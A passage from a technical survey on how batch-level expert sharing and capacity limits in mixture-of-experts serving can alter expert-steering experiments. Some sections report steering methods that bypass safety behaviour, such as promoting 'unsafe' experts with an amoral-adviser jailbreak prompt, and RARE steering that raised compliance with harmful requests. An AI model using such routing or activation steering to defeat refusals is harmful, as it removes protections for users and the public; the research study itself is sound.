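where T is the number of different experts the batch uses, b is the time to load one expert, B is the number of tokens and a is the time an expert needs for one token. When they timed Qwen3-30B-A3B, the layer's time rose with T in an almost perfectly straight line.

T grows quickly because different tokens choose different experts. If all N experts were equally popular and tokens chose independently, the expected number would be

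T = N × (1 − (1 − k/N)^B)

With 128 experts and k = 8, one token needs 8 experts, and 16 tokens would need about 82 if every expert were equally likely to be chosen. *SlimWise* (2026) points out that real routers choose some experts more often, which lowers the count. Oncescu and colleagues measured about 49 in Qwen3-30B-A3B with batches of up to 16. Pina and De Silva (2026), in *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing in Mixture-of-Experts and Recurrent Models*, found almost the same number and estimated that such a batch reads 22.4 GB of expert weights each time it generates one new token per request.

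*XShare* (Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a batch of size 32 needs 62% of the experts and a batch of size 64 needs 95%. The 95% figure is surprisingly high. Each token in the tested models uses one expert in 32, so the formula predicts 64% and 87%, and uneven popularity should lower both. *SERE* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports only 52% and 62% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where each token uses one expert in 16. The share varies between models, but in all of them a moderate batch needs many times more experts than a single token does.

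Reducing T speeds up decoding even if every token still uses k experts. When the number of experts loaded is limited, a popular target is likely to be available and can take any number of tokens, whereas under a per-expert capacity limit it is likely to be full.

### Opportunistic Expert Activation

At each layer and decoding step, the method of Oncescu and colleagues works as follows:

1. The router scores all the experts for each token and ranks them, as usual.
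2. Each token keeps its k₀ highest-ranked experts, where k₀ is smaller than k.
3. The program combines the experts from step 2 into one shared set for the batch. The processor loads only these experts.
4. Each token goes down the rest of its ranking and takes any expert in the shared set, skipping the others, until it has k experts.
5. The program rescales the router's scores for the token's final experts so that they sum to 1.

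Step 4 can give a token an expert far below its usual top k. Oncescu and colleagues tried forbidding this and got worse results.

The table shows their results with at most 16 requests per batch. The benchmarks cover competition mathematics (AIME and MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench). Scores are percentages.

| | Qwen3-30B, ordinary routing | Qwen3-30B, k₀ = 3 | Qwen3-235B, ordinary routing | Qwen3-235B, k₀ = 5 |
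|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.4 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 83.6 |
| GPQA | 60.2 | 58.6 | 68.4 | 67.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.1 | 61.2 | 68.5 | 66.1 |
| MATH-500 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Time per expert layer | 176 µs | 107 µs | 119 µs | 101 µs |

Latency in the expert layers fell by 39% in the smaller model and 15% in the larger one. The whole model speeds up by less, because attention and other steps take as long as before. According to the paper's abstract, there was no statistically significant loss of accuracy, but the LiveCodeBench score fell by 2.4 points, which is well outside the reported standard errors, and the discussion of the results lists it as an exception.

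Oncescu and colleagues also tested the method without step 4, so that each token used only its own k₀ experts. With k₀ = 3, the smaller model's AIME score fell from 80.0% to 51.2%, and the larger model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 63.4% to 5.7%. Scores fell less on MATH-500, from 93.5% to 91.1% in the smaller model and from 94.4% to 80.9% in the larger one. How much a model depends on experts loaded for other tokens therefore varies with the task.

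A request that decodes alone has no other tokens to share experts with, so it is routed as in the test without step 4. A researcher who sends one prompt at a time to a server with k₀ = 3 could therefore be steering a much weaker model than a researcher who keeps the batch full. The last few answers in an evaluation could also get worse because the other requests have finished.

By default, SGLang, the serving program that Oncescu and colleagues used, added a dummy token to a batch of seven to bring it to eight. They noticed that the dummy token made the processor load more additional experts than a real eighth token did, and they turned the padding off. If an operator left the padding on, the dummy token's experts would join the shared set, and real tokens could use them.

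### A target expert that ranks first or last

Suppose a layer has eight experts, k = 3 and k₀ = 1. Four requests are decoding, and a researcher steers token A towards expert 7. Without steering, the router ranks the experts for A in numerical order, from 1 to 8. Weak steering lifts expert 7 to third place, and strong steering lifts it to first. Ordinary routing would run expert 7 in both cases because it uses A's top three experts.

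The first choices of tokens C and D are experts 2 and 4. Token B's first choice is expert 7 in one batch and expert 6 in another. Steps 2 to 4 then give these results:

| Steering of A | B's first choice is 7: loaded | A uses | B's first choice is 6: loaded | A uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Expert 7 ranks third | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 1, 2, 7 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 4 |
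| Expert 7 ranks first | 2, 4, 7 | 7, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 6, 7 | 7, 2, 4 |

When expert 7 ranks first for token A, A uses it in any batch. When it ranks third, A uses it only if it ranks first for another token in the batch. Otherwise A uses the same three experts as without steering. If the researcher raised only expert 7's logit, those three experts also have the same weights, so the intervention has no effect on A at that layer.

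Strong steering also makes A lose expert 1, which the router originally ranked highest. Expert 1 drops to second place, so A can no longer get it loaded, and no other token has it as a first choice. Under ordinary routing, A would use experts 7, 1 and 2.

The same change also affects B, which isn't steered. In the batch where B's first choice is expert 6, suppose B's full ranking begins 6, 1, 7, 4. Without steering, B uses experts 6, 1 and 4. Strong steering of A adds expert 7 to the shared set and removes expert 1, so B uses 6, 7 and 4. Weak steering of A doesn't affect B at this layer, because A's first choice stays the same and so the shared set does too.

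The measured counts for Qwen3-30B-A3B give a rough estimate of how often a low-ranked target would run. With k₀ = 3, a batch loaded about 25 of the 128 experts. Three of those are the steered token's own top three, which leaves about 22 of the other 125. A target ranked fourth to eighth would therefore run about 18% of the time if the other tokens used it as often as the average expert. The chance would be higher if the other requests were on a similar subject, since similar tokens tend to use the same experts.

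Whether a promoted expert is certain to run therefore depends on how high the steering method ranks it. Fayyaz and colleagues' method always ranks the promoted expert first, so that expert runs in every batch at every layer they steer. Hidden-state steering doesn't ensure this, because a vector just strong enough to change the selection replaces the eighth-ranked expert, and the token is not guaranteed to keep the expert in that place.

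Even an expert that always runs can have a different weight in different batches, because of the rescaling in step 5. If the target expert has a router score of 0.30 and the token's other experts have scores of 0.20 and 0.10, the target's final weight is 0.50. If the only other experts available in the batch have scores of 0.05 each, its weight is 0.75. For a given hidden state, the batch doesn't change which experts are the first k₀ at a layer, but it can change how much each one contributes. Oncescu and colleagues describe these experts as a quality baseline that doesn't depend on the batch, which is true only of which ones run.

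Suppressing an expert usually works under this method, because step 4 reaches the lowest-ranked experts last, but it can fail in a very small batch. Two requests with k₀ = 3 load at most six experts, and each token can use up to eight, so it uses all the loaded experts. If the unsteered request loads the suppressed expert, the steered request uses it too, though normally with a very small weight.

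### Other ways to choose the shared set

Under Opportunistic Expert Activation, a token's lower choices have no influence on the shared set. Vankov and colleagues argue that experts chosen for individual tokens may be of limited use to the others, so XShare selects experts using the whole batch. Both methods start with each token's first few choices, but XShare then adds the experts with the highest gate scores summed over all tokens, up to a fixed budget. Each token then uses its top k experts from that set. In GPT-OSS-120B at batch size 16, keeping one expert per token with a budget of 24 raised output speed by 7–13% and lowered accuracy by about 0.6 to 1 point on three benchmarks.

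Under XShare, raising a target from outside a token's top k to the last place within it increases the target's total score, which can bring the target into the budget. If that happens, another expert drops out, and every token that was using that expert is routed to a different one. Weak steering can therefore cause spillover, unlike in the example above.

*BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) also loads a fixed number of experts, but doesn't guarantee any token its first choice. It estimates how much the layer's output would change if an expert were missing. For each token that requested the expert, a small linear predictor estimates the squared size of the expert's output, and *BASE* multiplies this by the squared gate weight. It then adds up these values over the batch and loads the M experts with the highest totals. In Qwen3-30B-A3B at batch size 16, M = 16 raised throughput by 60% and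 lowered average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 82.50% to 82.47%. With M = 10, accuracy fell to 76.4%, but the best competing method at a similar speed scored 46.9%.

If 16 tokens all have different first choices and M = 10, at least six must lose theirs. BASE squares the weights, which gives strong steering a large advantage. If the experts' outputs are equally large, a token steered with Athmaram and colleagues' bias (a weight of 0.96 instead of 0.42) counts about five times as much towards its first choice as an ordinary token does. A target that enters a token's top eight with a weight of 0.04 counts less than a hundredth as much as a normal first choice, so it would almost always need weight from other tokens to be loaded.

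BASE doesn't rescale a token's weights over the experts that run. Other requests can therefore determine whether a target expert runs at a given layer, but they don't change its weight there for a given hidden state.

### Replacing an expert with a similar one

The methods above send a token to another expert from its own ranking. SERE instead sends the token to the loaded expert most similar to the missing one. Before serving, Wu and colleagues run sample text through every expert and measure how similar their outputs are. During decoding, the program loads every token's top S experts, where S is 1 or 2 in their main tests. It redirects requests for any other expert to the most similar loaded one. If none is similar enough, it loads the requested expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B with S = 2 and a similarity threshold of 0.5, the time per output token fell from 44.4 to 32.8 milliseconds, and average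 accuracy fell from 82.2% to 80.4%.

If the expert targeted by steering ranks below the top S, whether it runs depends on the other tokens in the batch. SERE doesn't change the weights the router assigns, so an expert that replaces the target runs with the target's weight. A researcher who recorded only the router's choices and weights would think the intervention had succeeded.

It is doubtful that a substitute expert could produce the same effect. Wu and colleagues found that redirecting to the most similar expert worked better than redirecting to a random one, with average scores of 47.2% and 41.7% in a smaller Qwen model, but the most similar expert may still be a poor replacement. Abbasi and colleagues found that the outputs of different experts chosen for the same token were almost unrelated in direction, with an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.04. In their test with ten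 loaded experts, replacing missing experts with the most similar ones gave an average score of 27.5%, compared with 74.2% for leaving them out. The test used a tight budget and no similarity threshold, so it probably overstates the damage at SERE's recommended settings.

The threshold could protect some steering targets. Wu and colleagues found that every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has a few experts that are unlike any of the others. A target that is one of these experts would run whenever it is in the token's top k, even if it ranks last.

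Steering the whole batch can have the opposite problem under SERE. Suppose S = 1, there is no similarity threshold, and a researcher makes the same expert every token's first choice. SERE then loads only that expert and uses it in place of each token's other choices. An expert that should have a weight of 0.3 gets all of the weight, so the intervention looks much stronger than it would under ordinary routing.

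### How much the output changes

Pina and De Silva independently tested Opportunistic Expert Activation and XShare on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using passages from Wikipedia. They set a limit on how far the model's predicted probabilities could move, on average, from those under ordinary routing. At batch size 16, Opportunistic Expert Activation met that limit with k₀ = 5, and the most likely next token stayed the same at 92.8% of positions, compared with 91.9% for XShare. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the changes in accuracy were within the noise.

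So the most likely next token changed at roughly one position in 14, even at a fairly cautious setting and without steering. The model read fixed text in this test, so an early change couldn't lead to others, as it can in free generation, where a single different token can change the rest of an answer. However, these figures compare shared routing with ordinary routing, and two different batches under the same sharing method might differ by more or less.

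Vankov and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of different neighbours. They ran GPT-OSS-120B on batches from a single benchmark and on batches that mixed four. With one expert kept per token and a budget of 24, the model scored 85.0% on AIME 2025 in the single-benchmark batches and 93.3% in the mixed ones. The difference may be due to chance, because AIME has only 30 problems and the mixed batches scored about one point lower on GPQA.

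These tests used speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. With three proposed tokens, each request adds four tokens to the pass instead of one. A steered request can therefore influence the shared set of experts more, and proposed tokens that the large model later rejects can still change which experts other requests use.

Pina and De Silva also propose a version of Opportunistic Expert Activation that adds a bonus to the logits of experts loaded in the previous decoding step. At batch size 64, this reduced newly loaded experts per step from 9.0 to 4.4. With this rule, a token's routing depends on earlier batches as well as the current one. A steered request could keep affecting others after it has finished, because the experts it caused to be loaded get a bonus in the next step and may stay loaded.

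In the same study, Pina and De Silva ran an experiment close to steering, in which they added vectors to OLMoE's hidden states to push tokens towards experts that the batch as a whole favoured. At batch size 64, this reduced the number of experts loaded by only 3%, compared with 12% for swapping experts directly under the same limit on changes to the predictions. They were trying to save energy and didn't test whether steering for a particular behaviour depends on the other requests in the batch.

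### Where these methods run

A researcher who uses a standard installation of common serving software is unlikely to encounter any of these methods by accident, because none of the papers describes its method as a built-in option. SERE is the easiest to use, since Wu and colleagues published its code, including a vLLM add-on that takes one extra line to switch on. Oncescu and colleagues built their method into their own copy of SGLang, and Abbasi and colleagues ran BASE in vLLM with custom GPU code. Vankov and colleagues also used vLLM and expect XShare to be easy to add to such programs.

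SGLang has a feature with a similar purpose that doesn't change which experts a token uses. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) explains that large installations can store several copies of a busy expert, and SGLang chooses which copy processes each token. The copies have the same weights, so this choice can affect the output only through rounding.

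Someone who steers a model on a hosted service can be less certain whether one of these methods is in use. Researchers at Together AI, Amazon Web Services and Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group helped develop three of the four methods, and companies that serve models at this scale have an obvious reason to use them. The papers don't report that any of these companies has used them for its customers. Because the methods need no retraining, a provider could switch one on without changing the model's name or weights.

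The tests of Opportunistic Expert Activation and BASE applied the methods only during decoding and used ordinary routing for the prompt. The prompt pass also produces the first token of the answer, so sharing could change the effect of steering only from the second token onward. A researcher who measured steering only at the first token would see no effect of sharing.

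## What published steering experiments held fixed

Published steering experiments compare steered runs with unsteered ones, chosen experts with random ones, or free routing with fixed routing. Their results show that the choice of experts can determine whether steering works. None of their main comparisons varies the other requests in the batch.

### Experts linked to a behaviour

SteerMoE, the method of Fayyaz and colleagues, finds the experts to promote or suppress by counting. For each expert in each layer, the researchers record the share of tokens that have it among their top k in two sets of texts that show opposite behaviours. The difference between the two shares is the expert's risk difference:

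Δ = p₁ − p₂

To find experts linked to relying on a document, the researchers ask questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, with and without the passage that contains the answer. To find experts linked to safety, they pair the same request with a refusal and with a harmful answer, and count how often each expert is selected over the tokens of the response. They then promote the experts with the largest positive differences in selection rate between the two versions and suppress those with the largest negative ones, or the reverse.

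The method worked in both directions across six models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, steering towards the documents raised the share of correct answers from 28% to 45% on a test where documents contradict each other, and from 81% to 97% on questions about deliberately altered facts. In OLMoE, the gains were smaller, and the score on altered facts fell from 97% to 94%. On 50 harmful requests, steering GPT-OSS-120B towards unsafe experts lowered its share of safe answers from 100% to 90%. A jailbreak prompt that asks the model to play an amoral adviser had no effect alone, but combined with steering it lowered the share of safe answers to 0%.

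The controls test whether steering causes general damage. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 95% on an ordinary reading test with and without steering, and all the models continued to answer harmless requests. These controls could miss a batch effect if experts have a capacity limit, because an expert might be full in a batch of harmful requests but have room in a batch of reading questions, which contains different text.

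A limit on how many tokens an expert accepts could also distort the counts. Suppose a batch holds 100 tokens from safe answers and 100 from unsafe ones, and 30 of the safe tokens and 20 of the unsafe ones request an expert that can accept only 30. Counting requests gives a risk difference of +10 percentage points. If tokens are admitted in batch order and the researcher counts only those admitted, the difference is +30 points when the safe answers come first and −10 points when they come last. In the second case, the researcher would suppress an expert that the safe answers request more often.

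*Routes of Reasoning* edits router scores in the same way to make models reason more briefly. A language model labels each sentence of a reasoning trace with one of six behaviours, such as planning, deriving a result or checking earlier work. The researchers look for experts that the router selects more often during each behaviour, choose an edit using development problems, and test it on other problems. The edits shortened the output in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks, by a median of 30.4% and at most 63.3%. Accuracy never fell by more than half a point.

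Two comparisons support the choice of experts. Editing random sets of the same number of experts made the output longer in 14 of the 16 combinations. In all 16, a prompt asking for concise reasoning saved fewer tokens than the edits did.

Every edit that the researchers selected suppressed planning experts. On 100 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, this shortened the output by 22%, while suppressing the experts linked to checking lengthened it by 5%. *Routes of Reasoning* proposes that each round of checking starts with a plan, so fewer plans to check again lead to fewer rounds. To test this, the researchers split each trace of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B just after its first answer and steered only one part. Steering before the split barely changed the length of the reasoning up to the first answer (422 tokens against 441). Steering after it reproduced the reduction in length and raised accuracy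 from 84% to 97%.

They also returned to 314 points after the first answer and generated the next 170 or so tokens twice, once with steering and once without, using the same preceding text and random seed. The model finished its reasoning within that stretch 17% of the time with steering and 5% without. The comparison is well controlled for one text, but the seed fixes only the random numbers used to pick tokens, not which other requests share the batch.

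Answers that are 30% shorter also leave the batch earlier, so the steered and unsteered versions of a prompt may run alongside different requests. If the experts have a capacity limit, the two versions would then compete with different tokens for space in them.

Suppression would also move load to the remaining experts. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sets of experts most closely linked to planning, reflection and conclusion carried 15–23% of the routing weight. Suppose ten of 128 experts receive 20% of the requests, and a researcher suppresses them for every token. The average load on the other 118 rises from 0.87 to 1.08 times an even share, or from 69% to 87% of their capacity if the capacity factor is 1.25. More of them would then overflow, and a token could lose an expert even if suppression didn't change its own top k.

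### Forcing tokens along a path

Athmaram and colleagues steer tokens towards one chosen expert in each of many layers, a sequence they call an expert path. To build a path, they run tokens that clearly express a concept, such as "prayer" and "scripture" for religion, and record each token's highest-ranked expert in every layer. The most common expert in each layer becomes the target for that layer.

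The main control is a random path, which adds the same bias to a randomly drawn expert in each layer. In the experiment with the colon in Python code, digits made up 79.2% of the generated text with steering and 1.8% with the random path, which is the 44-fold effect the paper reports. Digits made up 8.7% of the unsteered model's text, so steering increased their share about nine-fold. The reported effect is larger because the random path reduced the share of digits.

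Other controls separate an expert's identity from its general properties. A path built from Chinese religious words raised the probability of English religious words to 7.1 times its value under the random path. The increase was 3.7 times as large as with experts used equally often, and 6.6 times as large as with experts whose outputs were equally large. However, the absolute probability rose only from 0.12% to 0.83%, and the generated text hardly changed.

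Steering tokens along a random path would account for some batch effects under a capacity limit, because it would also overflow an expert. But the target and the random expert might have different numbers of free places. Suppose each has 160 places and receives 256 steered tokens. If 200 unsteered tokens are also routed to the target, 35% of all tokens routed there get a place. If only 20 unsteered tokens are routed to the random expert, 58% get a place there. The comparison would then probably understate the target's effect. Matching experts on their average use doesn't solve this, since the busiest experts change with the kind of text.

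Athmaram and colleagues also steered only some of the generated tokens, which suggests what interrupted access to a target might do. The table shows the share of digits in 12 generated tokens, averaged over 30 prompts.

| Tokens steered | Share of digits |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5% |
| First only | 21% |
| First four | 60% |
| All after the fourth | 41% |
| All | 79% |

Steering one token more than doubled the share of digits across all 12 tokens. The favoured explanation is that digits in the text make further digits more likely. If so, a steered token that reaches its target expert in one batch but not in another could make the two answers diverge, even if nothing else differs afterwards. Leaving the first four tokens unsteered also removed about half of the effect. The comparison with token dropping isn't exact, because unsteered tokens here used their ordinary experts, while a strongly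 steered token that was dropped would lose the expert that holds most of its gate weight.

The size of that weight also affects steering. When the researchers set the religion expert's weight to 0.42 before rescaling, close to that of a naturally top-ranked expert, the probability of religious words rose to 3.45 times its unsteered value. At a weight of 0.125, the probability was 0.95 times its unsteered value, so the effect had disappeared. Under Opportunistic Expert Activation, the serving method that shares loaded experts across a batch, the target expert's weight can depend on which other experts are loaded. These measurements suggest that steering strength could then vary between batches even when the target expert runs in all of them.

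In an experiment with OLMoE, a side effect of the intervention hid its intended effect. OLMoE doesn't rescale the selected experts' weights to sum to 1, so a bias of 8 raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98, and the share of digits stayed at 4%. When Athmaram and colleagues restored the natural total, the same path raised the share to 28%, compared with almost none for a random path. If they had recorded only which experts the router selected, and not the delivered weight, they would have concluded that the path did nothing in OLMoE.

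The same paper contains a test that resembles token dropping. In one layer, the researchers removed a target expert that the router had selected without steering, and compared the result with removing a similar expert that wasn't a target. For religion, the probability of religious words was 0.26 percentage points lower when the target was removed, with a confidence interval from 0.62 lower to 0.04 higher, so there was no reliable difference between removing the two experts. Because both runs lost an expert, the test doesn't show that losing one is harmless. It is also weak evidence about steered tokens, because the steering bias gives the target far more weight than a top-ranked expert normally has.

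### Steering with the original routing

Zhang and colleagues take the opposite approach and try to keep the experts unchanged. RARE, their method, first removes the part of a steering vector v that affects the router. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same directions as the router's rows, the remaining vector is

v′ = v − Q Qᵀ v

In the toy router, the rows span both coordinates of the hidden state, so the projection would remove the whole vector. Real routers have many directions that don't affect the router's scores. To add one to the toy example, suppose the hidden state has a third coordinate that every router row gives zero weight. For v = (−0.5, 1, 2), the projection then leaves (0, 0, 2). This steering can still affect what the experts compute from the third coordinate, but it can't change which experts are selected.

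To correct the drift at later layers, RARE takes the router input h₀ that it stored from an unsteered run and replaces the steered input h′ with

h₀ + (I − Q Qᵀ)(h′ − h₀)

The corrected state takes the part that determines the router's logits from the unsteered run and the rest from the steered run. In the toy example, if the unsteered state is h₀ = (2, 1, 0) and the steered state is h′ = (1.5, 1.8, 3), the corrected state is (2, 1, 3). Its logits are the original 2, 1, −2 and 1.5, so the token still goes to experts 1 and 4. The method applies this correction at 22 of Mixtral's 32 layers and 37 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48.

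In tests on six models, the best version of RARE raised the models' rate of compliance with harmful requests from 8.9% to 53.3%. The same steering vectors without the projection and correction reached 14.6%. The gap appeared in all six models and ranged from 20 to 64 points. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far steering moved the router logits in the last 16 layers of Mixtral. Ordinary steering moved them by a cosine distance of up to 0.119 from the unsteered run. With RARE, the largest distance was 0.004 and most were below 0.00001.

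Steering still had side effects when the routing was kept fixed. The average score on a sample of MMLU questions fell from 77.8% to 67.8%. When the researchers used RARE to replace facts, success rose from 16.8% to 96.3%, but the share of neighbouring facts that the models still preferred fell from 85.0% to 22.9%.

SteerMoE reached 46.3% on the same harmful requests when Zhang and colleagues combined it with the jailbreak prompt. So a method that deliberately changes experts and one that prevents such changes both worked. Routing depended more on the subject of the request than on whether the model complied, which helps explain this result. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request shared 7.2 of their eight most-used experts per layer on average, while refusals of different requests shared 6.7. In GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 7.9 and 5.3. Zhang and colleagues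 don't rule out experts linked to behaviour, and SteerMoE could be working through the few experts that do differ.

If routing depends mostly on a request's subject, requests on similar subjects will tend to compete for the same experts in a batch, whether the model refuses or complies. A steering test made up entirely of such requests would then load those experts more heavily than ordinary mixed traffic would.

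### Why fixed routing is not a test of the batch

On Mixtral, restoring the unsteered routing raised the average success rate of steering from 9.5% to 51.8%. This is the strongest evidence in these papers that routing affects steering, because only the expert choices differed between the two conditions.

We can't use the size of the difference to estimate how often other requests change a token's experts, because here the steering vectors caused the changes. If competition for places disrupted routing on one prompt in ten, and each disruption did as much harm as the steering vectors did, the average success rate would fall from 51.8% to 47.6%. Nobody knows whether either assumption is close to the truth. Dropping one of a token's experts without replacing it may do more harm than switching the token to another expert, or less if the dropped expert had a small weight.

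Under a capacity limit, preserving the logits would fix only which experts the router selects for a token. The same steered prompt could therefore be processed by different experts in two batches, even if RARE worked perfectly.

RARE would have an advantage in that setting because it could prevent steering one request from displacing another. Suppose the batch is the same in the steered and unsteered runs, and admission depends only on logits and batch order. If RARE preserved every steered token's logits exactly at every layer, every expert would admit the same tokens in both runs. In practice, RARE doesn't correct every layer, so some displacement could still occur.

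### What the papers report about batches

All four papers write a layer's output as a sum over every expert in the token's top k. This formula has no capacity limit, so it describes dropless routing, but the program that served the model during the tests may have applied different rules.

Zhang and colleagues, Athmaram and colleagues and *Routes of Reasoning* don't state the batch size, which prompts ran together or whether routing was dropless. The main text of Fayyaz and colleagues doesn't give batch settings either. The omission is understandable, because the batch would make no difference with dropless routing and exact arithmetic. There is no particular reason to think that a capacity limit affected any of the results.

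The papers measure other kinds of variation. *Routes of Reasoning* uses eight random seeds on its smallest benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems, and three on the others. Different seeds produce answers of different lengths, so they can also change which requests run together. The spread between seeds may therefore include some effect of the batch, but there is no way to tell how much.

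Athmaram and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling prompts, and for one result they compare the religion path with 30 random paths. Resampling shows how much a result depends on the choice of prompts. If 60 prompts ran in a single batch, resampling couldn't show what would have happened to the same prompts in a different batch. Repeating the whole experiment wouldn't show this either if the program grouped the prompts the same way each time, because each prompt would share its batch with the same other prompts.

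### Rounding near a tie

Rounding is the one source of batch dependence that remains in dropless models. It can make a total depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A logit is a sum of thousands of products. Programs split such sums into parts so that many processor units can work at once, and the best split can depend on how many tokens are in the batch. Different splits can round differently, though the resulting differences are usually tiny. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. Calculating router scores more precisely doesn't remove the problem, because the hidden state that reaches the router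 already contains rounding differences from earlier steps.

These differences change a token's experts only if the expert in place k and the one just below it have nearly equal logits. Steering can create such a tie. In the toy router, the vector v = (−0.5, 1) moved a token from experts 1 and 4 to experts 2 and 4. Using a fraction of the same vector gives these logits:

| Strength | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 4 | Selected |
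|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 1.500 | 1 and 4 |
| 0.66 | 1.670 | 1.660 | 1.665 | 1 and 4 |
| 0.67 | 1.665 | 1.670 | 1.668 | 2 and 4 |
| 1 | 1.500 | 2.000 | 1.750 | 2 and 4 |

At a strength of two-thirds, all three logits are equal. Close to that value, a rounding difference of less than 0.01 can change which two experts run. The same is true for any token whose experts change as steering gets stronger, because the logit of the expert that drops out must cross the logit of the one that replaces it. A researcher who tests many strengths will therefore probably bring some tokens close to a tie, even if those logits were far apart without steering.

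The damage depends on how much the tied experts contribute. With k = 2, as in Mixtral and the toy router, the second expert can carry up to half the weight, while with k = 8 the last selected expert often carries little. Rounding is also unlikely to prevent a strongly promoted target from being selected, since a bias of 8 puts it far above the other experts. SteerMoE sets the target only about 0.01 above the highest score, but when k is 2 or more, the target stays selected even if rounding swaps the top two experts.

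A change of expert can still have lasting effects because it alters the hidden state at every later layer. If the two most likely next tokens have similar probabilities, it may also change which one the model chooses, and all later tokens then follow from a different text. The experiments with digits show how quickly one changed token can lead to others like it.

Both the number and the contents of other requests can matter here. In a mixture-of-experts layer, each expert processes all the tokens routed to it together. If steering one request sends a token to a different expert, the groups at both experts change size. A program that changes its order of additions with group size could then produce slightly different results for the unsteered tokens in those groups. This spillover can occur without any capacity limit, though it is usually tiny.

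### GPT-4 and the load on a server

In 2023, users noticed that GPT-4 could give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token. In the blog post *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023), Sherman Chann conjectured that capacity limits were the cause. He based this on Puigcerver and colleagues' observation that tokens from different texts compete for places when they share a group. The conjecture fitted the behaviour, but outsiders couldn't test it directly because OpenAI hadn't published the model's design.

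*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why the same prompt can get different answers even without capacity limits. Kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations, usually give identical results when run twice on the same batch. But many of them add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which can change the rounding. A busy server uses larger batches than a quiet one, so a user who sends the same prompt twice may get different rounding and eventually a different answer.

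The company tested this by generating 1,000 answers to one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model, at temperature zero. This produced 80 different texts, which all matched for the first 102 tokens. After the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers for each token in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

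Changing only the arithmetic removed the visible differences, which is good evidence that rounding alone can cause them. It doesn't prove that rounding caused the differences in GPT-4's answers in 2023, because the test used a different model on a different server, and rounding and competition for experts can both affect the same system. Dense models also show such differences, so varying answers alone aren't a sign that tokens are competing for experts.

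Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't always use the fastest order of additions. In a test with Qwen3-8B, a dense model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts with the ordinary version of vLLM and 55 seconds with its first batch-invariant version. An improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the ordinary version. That slowdown is often acceptable for a steering experiment. However, routing would still depend on the batch under a capacity limit, because a token can have exactly the same logits in two batches but its requested expert may be full in only one of them.

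### Measurements that are missing

Hayes and colleagues showed that, when expert capacity is limited, the other requests in a batch can change a model's answer to an unsteered prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that changing which experts process a steered prompt can greatly affect how well the steering works. No published experiment appears to have applied the same steering to the same prompt under a capacity limit while changing the other requests in the batch.

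Such an experiment would first have to measure how often the router picks the target expert for a steered token, and how often that expert then processes the token. The papers on steering report changes in behaviour, and some report changes in the router's choices. If experts have a capacity limit, neither measurement would show whether steering failed because the target expert had no effect or because it never processed the token.

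The main results also don't include a test of whether steering one request changes the answers to unsteered requests in the same batch. The side-effect tests in these papers give the steered model other prompts, such as reading tests or harmless requests. In a dropless model, the unsteered answers should stay the same apart from rounding, so testing for this spillover would be most useful in a system with capacity limits, expert choice or shared loading of experts.

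The existing results aren't enough to work out the size of these effects, because it would also depend on the rule that determines which tokens a full expert processes.

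## How an experiment can control for the batch

The controls that a steering experiment needs depend on how the model assigns tokens to experts. The table compares the routing rules, leaving out rounding. "Steering every token alike" means adding the same vector directly to every token's router input.

| Routing rule | What decides whether an expert processes a token | Which other tokens matter | Does steering every token alike change assignments at that layer? | Spillover | What removes the dependence |
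|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropless token choice | The token's own top k | None | Yes | No | Nothing to remove |
| Capacity limit, batch order | Top k, then the rank of the request and the token's position | Those that request the same expert | Yes, until the expert is full | Yes | Room for every token at every expert |
| Capacity limit, gate weight | Top k, then the size of the gate weight | Those that request the same expert | Yes, until the expert is full | Yes | Room for every token at every expert |
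| Expert choice | The token's rank among all scores for that expert | All tokens in the pool | No, with raw or sigmoid scores | Yes | Stored cut-offs |
| Stored cut-offs | The token's own score | None | Yes | No | Nothing to remove, unless the program also caps the load |
| Shared expert loading | The token's own ranking and the set of loaded experts | All tokens decoding in the same pass | Yes | Yes | Ordinary routing |

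### Three effects to measure

Let b stand for everything else in the batch: the other texts, their order, and whether the researcher steers them too. Let Y(1, b) be the outcome for a token when the researcher steers it in batch b, and Y(0, b) the outcome for the same token in the same batch without steering. The outcome can be whether the target expert processes the token (1 or 0), or a measurement of the final answer. There are then three effects to measure:

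- The fixed-batch effect is Y(1, b) − Y(0, b), the change that steering causes in one particular batch.
- The average effect is the mean of that difference over many batches, chosen in a stated way.
- The spillover is the change in the outcome of an unsteered token when the researcher steers a different token in its batch.

In the earlier expert-choice example, the same steering failed in one batch and succeeded in another. The fixed-batch effect on selection is therefore 0 in the first batch and 1 in the second, averaging 0.5. In the second batch, the spillover on the displaced token is −1.

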